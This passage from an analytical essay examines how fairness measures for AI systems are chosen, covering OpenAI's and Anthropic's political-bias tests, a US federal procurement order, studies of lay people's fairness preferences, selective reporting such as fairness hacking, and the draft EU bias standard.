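The test varies the user's first name, which some chatbots store. Suppose Laura and Mark ask for career ideas in identical words, and over many trials Laura gets nursing and teaching while Mark gets engineering and law. Only the name changed, so it must have caused the difference. The tester doesn't need the causal graph that a full test of counterfactual fairness would require. Neither user would notice, because each sees only their own answers, but the study points out that subtle differences across hundreds of millions of users could reinforce stereotypes.

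A name is only one clue to who somebody is, so the test would miss a chatbot that gave worse answers to people who write in a dialect. It would also miss one that gave Laura and Mark equally bad advice.

OpenAI still runs a first-person fairness evaluation, which appears in its system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026). It is the only test in the GPT-5.6 card's chapter on bias. That chapter does not include political bias, which OpenAI had measured nine months earlier.

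### Two tests of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On the US–Mexico border, for instance, the neutral question asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

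OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer on five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's viewpoint with charged language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias. Two older models were also scored, o3 at 0.138 and GPT-4o at 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal questions produced more bias in the models' answers than charged conservative ones did.

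OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on its denominator, as Amsterdam's false positive share did, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 5 per cent of responses were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 0.2 per cent of the political ones. If only one response in 1,000 answered a politically slanted question, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the answers to such questions. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of slanted questions.

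Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In each pair, the two political sides ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. A Claude model grades whether both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported, which Anthropic calls even-handedness. Anthropic separately records whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

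| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, 97 per cent, but acknowledged opposing views less often than any other model in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 per cent for even-handedness.

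The two companies' tests can give the same chatbot different scores. Suppose a chatbot tells liberals that conservatives are heartless and tells conservatives that liberals are fools, with equal warmth and at equal length. Anthropic's main measure could give it a high score because it treats both sides alike. OpenAI's would penalise every answer for amplifying the user's view.

Scores on Anthropic's test have since risen close to the maximum. In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without added instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gain in even-handedness to humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. In October it reported 99 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt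 Test Beside It* (2026).

### Equal treatment, accuracy and refusals

Neither company's political test measures whether the answers are true. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for political conversations, but tests it separately, on other questions.

Suppose a city capped rents, and reliable records show that the cap reduced building. One user asks a chatbot how the cap reduced building, and another asks how the cap increased building.

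| The chatbot's two answers | Equal treatment | Factual accuracy | Equal refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full, confident explanations | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A full explanation of the fall; a brief correction for the other user | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A full explanation of the fall; no answer for the other user | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No answer for either user | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row fails on equal treatment because Anthropic's measure requires helpful answers to both requests. The second row passes on refusals only if the grader counts a correction as an answer rather than a refusal.

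This conflict is often avoidable, unlike the ones Chouldechova and Kleinberg proved for any imperfect predictor when base rates differ. A chatbot can pass all three tests whenever it can answer both requests truthfully, as it can in most disputes about values. It can often pass them in disputes about facts too, by setting out the best evidence for the weaker side and saying that it is weaker.

In some pairs, however, only a false answer would satisfy one of the users, so no chatbot can be accurate and equally helpful to both. If 10 per cent of a test's pairs were like this, a chatbot that never argued for a falsehood could score at most 90 per cent for even-handedness. A score of 98.3 per cent suggests that Anthropic's test contains few such pairs, or that the grader accepts some answers it shouldn't. Whoever writes the questions therefore controls how much the measures conflict, much as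 a hospital controls its base rates by choosing what to predict.

### What neutrality is worth to a developer

A company that sells to the public has an obvious reason to avoid offending half of it. Anthropic writes that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day in November 2026.

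On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

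In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the memo.

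The memo sets no passing score, unlike the four-fifths rule or Meta's settlement. At a minimum, an agency must ask for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guides and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and the memo gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method. Anthropic had published a test of this kind four weeks earlier. A developer with a good score can give it to an agency, which has no official measure to compare it with.

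The timing only partly supports the interest argument. OpenAI published its evaluation in October 2025 and Anthropic published its automated one in November, while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). But Anthropic had been training Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024, and had reported results from a manual version of the paired test since February 2025, five months before the order. The order therefore did not create the measure, though politics may have made the company more eager to advertise it.

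### Measures from outside the companies

Outside researchers have often chosen different measures, commonly the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover little of what users ask. That objection suits a company whose models might get an embarrassing position on the chart, but independent evidence supports a related objection. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the questionnaire to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and 300 configurations. Most leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected their positions.

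*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes that models predict on real parliamentary motions with how parties voted. This tests for bias that paired essays can miss, because a chatbot could argue equally well for and against a ballot measure and still advise every undecided voter to support it. Requests for voting advice appeared in only about 0.01 per cent of US conversations in a week analysed in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). But in its later review of the midterms, the company found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they may have little other information.

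*Poli-Bias* (2026) is closer to Anthropic's method. It gives models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and compares their analyses. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest disparities. They rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises substantially reduced both models' measured bias. How biased they appear therefore depends on whether a one-sided refusal counts as bias, and the rent-cap example involves the same choice.

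The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on its own set of 36 mirrored pairs, using a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found the models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that failed on 8 per cent of such pairs would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 36.

### A grader from the same company

Anthropic says it uses models to grade the answers because checking thousands by hand would take too much labour, and because models apply its instructions more consistently than people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgments, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise.

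Much of the graders' 92 per cent agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed a random 90 per cent of pairs would agree 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' even-handedness scores for the models. But there were only six models, and Llama 4 scored far below the others, so the correlation is weak evidence that the graders would rank the other five in the same order.

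The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic's stricter reading seems right, but the disagreement shows how much a score can depend on what the grader counts as engagement.

A grader from the same family as the model may also miss the model's biases. If Claude treats a slanted phrase as neutral, it may both write the phrase and approve it. Using GPT-5 as a second grader reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Anthropic wrote both graders' instructions and the requests they judged.

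Publishing the test is the best answer to these worries. Anthropic released its requests and grading instructions, so a critic can change the grader, add topics or rerun the test on a rival's model. OpenAI's post gives ten sample questions and a shortened version of its grading instructions, which is enough to understand the method but not to repeat the test. Anthropic hopes a shared standard will benefit the whole industry, though it would benefit Anthropic in particular if the standard were its own. A public test is also easier to train for, so a score that rises from 95 to 98 per cent could mean a fairer model or one better fitted to the test's 1,350 pairs.

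### Why the tests measure balance

These developers chose the measure, wrote the questions and supplied the grader, so their interests could influence the results more than in any of the earlier cases. Yet two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude on Anthropic's main measure, although Anthropic had instructed Claude to be even-handed and gave Gemini no such instructions. Anthropic also warned that very different measures might produce quite different results. In its post, OpenAI compared its new models only with its older ones.

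Developers' interests better explain why their political tests leave out accuracy. Grading accuracy on disputed topics would require a list of correct answers, and a company that published one on immigration or crime would anger some of its customers and perhaps the government. Testing for balance offends fewer people. The omission hurts users who receive a persuasive case for something false, and they are unlikely to find out. It is more noticeable under the federal order, which puts truth first, because the published political scores measure only neutrality.

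A developer's choice of measure can have reasonable explanations besides self-interest. Many political questions have no answer key because the answers depend on values. A developer may also sincerely believe that a chatbot used by millions should help people reason rather than steer them, and people with no commercial interest could agree. *Poli-Bias* also compares paired answers, but it pairs countries rather than parties.

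Developers still choose pairs of prompts that reflect their market. Anthropic's test mainly covers current US politics, and OpenAI drew its topics from the main US party platforms and prominent cultural disputes. If a chatbot repeated the same stereotype about a religious minority to Democrats and Republicans, a comparison of the two answers would find no difference.

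## Who would choose differently, and who gets to choose

The decision subjects did not choose the fairness measure in any of the seven cases. Amsterdam came closest by consulting benefit recipients, but it went ahead over their objection. Leaving decision subjects out would matter less if they wanted the same measures as developers, and several groups of researchers have tried to find out whether they do.

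### What potential borrowers chose

For *I think this is fair*, researchers from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu met 30 people individually for nearly two hours each. None had training in AI, and about half had applied for a loan. Each examined a model that rated people's credit as good or bad from 20 features, such as age, savings and whether the applicant had given a telephone number. They selected the features that worried them, chose a fairness measure for each, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate.

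Four people cared only about which features the model should learn from, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 26 produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Equal approval rates among people alike in some relevant way, such as savings | 18 |
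| Similar results for similar people | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Participants chose predictive parity, the measure closest to a lender's own concerns, at most three times. Nobody chose demographic parity, although regulators and civil rights groups often ask for it. Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different features, while experts usually apply one measure to all of them. The participants were also strict. For counterfactual fairness by age, they would accept an average deviation of 6 per cent, whereas the four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20 per cent.

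The most popular measure is weaker than its name suggests. In this study, the tester changes only one feature on the form, whereas Kusner and colleagues' original version also changes everything that follows from group membership. A lender can pass this study's test by deleting the feature, because a model that isn't given an applicant's age cannot respond to a change in it, even if other features reveal roughly how old she is. The example lender could pass the test for group membership and still approve the two groups at very different rates. Developers would find this measure easy to meet, and meeting it might change very little.

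The sample was also small, and 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree. The figure of 31 is the number of pairs, so a participant who applied counterfactual fairness to six features was counted six times.

A follow-up by much the same team, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), gave people more freedom by asking 18 participants to describe fairness in their own words before showing them any measures. The participants then turned their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check. The largest type, with 18 criteria from 12 people, specified which features the model could use or how much weight it could give them. Ten of these criteria banned features outright. One participant wanted to ban gender, foreign-worker status and the telephone question.

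Leaving features such as sex out of a model is called fairness through unawareness. Researchers reject it because other features reveal the missing ones. That objection is good if the aim is equal results, but weaker if a borrower thinks that her sex, or whether she has a phone, is none of the bank's business.

Three of the criteria limited how often the model wrongly refused creditworthy people, without comparing groups. A developer that equalized error rates by treating one group worse would satisfy many group measures but could exceed such a limit. Demographic parity also reappeared when two participants combined it with counterfactual fairness.

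### Other experiments and other answers

Earlier experiments with larger samples disagree with these results and with one another. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed crowdworkers two invented algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with each person's actual outcome, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Each participant answered up to 20 such questions, and software identified which of four fairness measures best matched their answers. Demographic parity was the best match for 80 of 100 participants when the algorithms predicted crime, and for 73 of 100 when they predicted skin cancer. Predictive parity was the best match for two participants in the crime scenario and none in the skin cancer scenario.

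The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that most people would prefer equal error rates for crime. But the four measures they tested did not include equal false positive rates, the measure ProPublica had used against COMPAS. When they replaced demographic parity with other measures, including equal false positive rates, most participants did not clearly fit any of them.

The format may have favoured demographic parity, because with ten coloured figures on a screen, it is easier to count the bad predictions in each group than to check error rates. In a smaller test, the researchers displayed the values for every measure so participants didn't have to count. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

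In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 crowdworkers to choose between imperfect models for granting bail. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) summarises their result as a preference for equal opportunity. The crowdworkers did not all agree that a model was better than a human judge.

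Some lay people also support the measures that developers favour. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study by Saxena and colleagues of loan decisions, in which people preferred a rule similar to calibration. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), people who assessed a kidney-placement model for racial fairness gave a weight of 0.44 to equal errors, 0.42 to predictions that mean the same thing for every group, and only 0.14 to equal predictions.

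Many people may have no settled preference. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose between pairs of hiring models, and 89 per cent showed no particular preference about any fairness measure. Of the rest, 41 people favoured equal opportunity and cared little about equal selection rates, while 22 had the opposite priorities. These data are weak, because the researchers estimated seven preferences for each person from 20 either-or choices, and because 94.8 per cent of participants had supposedly developed a machine-learning model, which is hard to believe of ordinary crowdworkers.

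### What people understand

A preference between fairness measures means little if the person has misunderstood them. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one measure, in the form of a hiring rule, and tested them on it. The average score was 53 per cent, which is not much better than guessing because most of the questions had only two possible answers. People did worst on the version of equal opportunity that concerned qualified candidates who received no offer. Some couldn't see why an employer would turn down a qualified candidate.

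How well people thought they understood the rule was unrelated to their scores. Those who understood it least also objected to it least, although the link was weak. Saha and colleagues worry that this pattern could leave serious problems uncorrected.

People's judgments of fairness also depend on how information is presented. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021), a study of 80 people, found that the type of chart significantly changed how fair a system seemed. The Glasgow researchers explained the measures at much greater length than most surveys do, and their participants could explain their choices. But their software also listed each measure's strengths and limitations, and a different list might have led participants to choose differently.

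These studies suggest that a company could consult its users honestly and still influence their answers through its wording or charts. They don't identify a measure that the public wants.

### How developers choose

Balayn and Gadiraju (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, interviewed 30 developers and found no common standard in their concerns or practices. This counts against a simple version of the interest argument, in which every developer works out which measure suits the business and adopts it. But it also means that developers have no professional norm to cite when a manager prefers a more flattering measure.

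Habit and convenience explain many choices of measure. According to research reviewed in *I think this is fair*, experts sometimes take a measure from their organisation's standard set or reuse one from an earlier evaluation. Software toolkits typically offer only the common measures. Researchers have proposed 109 measures, yet nearly half of the studies that try to reduce bias rely on just one. These choices don't require a selfish motive, but a company's standard set may reflect its lawyers' advice, in which case a choice now made out of habit was originally made in the company's interest.

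*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest interview evidence that commercial interests affect fairness assessments. The study involved 33 practitioners at three technology companies. They struggled to choose measures and collect suitable data, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. These causes can overlap within one team. If managers won't pay for data on a group that buys little, the team's report that it has no data is true, but the shortage has a commercial cause.

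A change in circumstances can help to show why a lender doesn't report true positive rates. If the reason is that it lacks data on the people it refuses, it should start reporting once a credit bureau supplies the data. If the reason is that calculating the rates is inconvenient, it should start once its software calculates them automatically. If it has the data and the software and still doesn't report the rates, interest becomes a more likely explanation. Interviews are poorly suited to finding this out, because developers may not notice that their employer's interests affect their work, or may not admit it.

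### Choosing after the results are in

A developer can also run many tests and publish the best result. Meding and Hagendorff (2024) named this *fairness hacking*, after *p-hacking*, in which scientists try different analyses until one looks significant. The developer can keep the measure and change the groups being compared, or keep the groups and look for a measure that the system passes. The example lender could easily do the second by publishing its equal error rates and leaving out its approval rates and predictive values.

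Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a related problem, *D-hacking*, which can happen by accident. A developer builds many models and keeps the one with the best fairness result, but part of that result is luck and will not carry over to new applicants. Suppose a lender tests 20 models, each of which would really approve 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other, an impact ratio of 0.7. With 500 test applicants from each group, each model has about a 4 per cent chance of scoring 0.8 or better. If the models' errors were independent, the chance of at least one scoring that high would be about 55 per cent. Testing the models on the same applicants makes their errors correlated, so the real chance would be lower.

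This is awkward for fair-lending experts, who want lenders to search through many models for a less discriminatory one. The remedy is to test the chosen model again on new applicants.

Both papers use data to show that these practices are possible, but not that companies engage in them. Northpointe's late appeal to predictive parity and the hiring vendors' habit of rebuilding models until they pass look similar to these practices. But Northpointe could not have hidden figures that were already public, and the vendors present their method as good practice.

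An outsider could check whether published impact ratios cluster just above 0.8. But a cluster would be ambiguous, because developers who honestly improved their models until they passed would also produce one. Records of a company's unpublished tests would be much better evidence.

### The draft European standard

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Technical standards describe how providers, the Act's term for developers, can meet these requirements. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains in its listing for a related standard.

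The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October 2026, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026). Under the draft, a provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider must also choose and justify a measure for each risk, set its error tolerances before testing, and record these decisions in a "bias profile". The draft states that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once, but it does not specify which should take priority.

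Two of these rules are stricter than current practice in the cases. The first requires the provider to show that its system is acceptable, which matters for small groups. With 30 applicants from a group, an ordinary significance test will often miss a real disparity, so the system will appear to pass. If the provider bears the burden of proof, too little data should count against the provider.

Setting tolerances in advance also makes fairness hacking harder, but a provider could still test its system privately and then write down a tolerance it knows the system will meet. An authority could prevent some of this by requiring a dated copy of the bias profile before testing starts, much as Srivastava and colleagues registered their prediction.

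The provider still decides what counts as fair. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". "Including" leaves room for other kinds of bias, but a lender that doesn't mind unequal approval rates could try to argue that such differences are outside the scope.

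Authorities can see the bias profile, but the people the system makes decisions about can't. Napolitano adds that most high-risk systems need no outside audit before release, because providers assess their own compliance. Someone rejected by a CV screener therefore won't learn which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it thought acceptable. The draft also requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes, so a hiring tool could pass even if the recruiters who use its rankings hire very few women.

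Members of the public have some chance to object. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that stakeholders in a member country can comment on drafts even if they don't belong to the national standards body. But their comments may come too late for the first version. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, have adopted a temporary fast track for AI standards that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well at the comment stage. The bodies then leave the comments for the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, a change that a trade union had successfully argued for could be delayed until then.

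*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can feasibly or legitimately settle such matters. There is still time to debate this, because an amendment to the Act has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

### Which remedy would close which route

Reformers have proposed several ways to limit developers' control over fairness measures. Each addresses only some of the points at which interests can influence the choice of measure.

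| Remedy | Choice of measure | Grouping and tolerance | Prediction target | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the measure | Closes | Closes if the law fixes these too | Leaves open | Closes if publication is compulsory |
| Developers publish their choices before testing | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes if they must justify the target | Makes harder |
| Affected people help to choose | Narrows | Narrows if they see the details | Narrows if they join early enough | Leaves open |
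| Auditors examine the objective | Leaves open | Leaves open | Exposes | Leaves open |

Setting the measure by law is the most direct remedy, but the details have to be right. New York City's hiring law left the rules on pooling data unclear, and lending law gave Upstart and its monitor no rule for how much accuracy to give up. The larger risk is that a legally required measure suits some systems but is misleading for others, as the impact ratio would have been for the hospital risk score.

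Publication doesn't require anybody to agree on the right measure. But a company that published while its competitors stayed silent would be at a disadvantage, as pymetrics found. Requiring every vendor to publish would remove that disadvantage.

The people affected by an algorithm also disagree with one another about what is fair. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) helped 13 content creators and dating-app users design fairness measures for the platforms they use. Participants' preferences could conflict with one another's and with the company's goals, and most participants were unsure how the algorithms worked. Even if affected people have a say, someone has to decide whose preference prevails, and that will usually be the company.

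A simple vote would not solve this. The indifferent majority of Yokota and Nakao's crowdworkers would have outvoted everyone who cared about fairness. The 26 potential borrowers would have chosen a measure that a lender can satisfy by deleting a column of data. People would probably choose better if they could see the consequences first. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this, in which people explore a system's data and predictions while an interviewer asks what they think is fair.

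All three remedies can fail if the system predicts the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. Auditors would also ask who benefits, who bears the errors and who can contest a decision. In the hospital case, the developer would have had to answer the first question by explaining why it used cost as a proxy for illness.

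Such an audit has no pass mark, so its value depends on the auditor's independence and on what happens after a bad report. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the audit to existing impact assessments instead of creating a new regulator. They also want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it. The AI Act's impact assessment only encourages their participation "where appropriate".

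The easiest improvement for Europe would be to publish the bias profiles. Providers will already have to write them, so publication would need no new tests. Parts of a profile might reveal trade secrets, but a lender could tell applicants what its model predicts, which fairness measure it uses and how large a gap it accepts without revealing how the model works.
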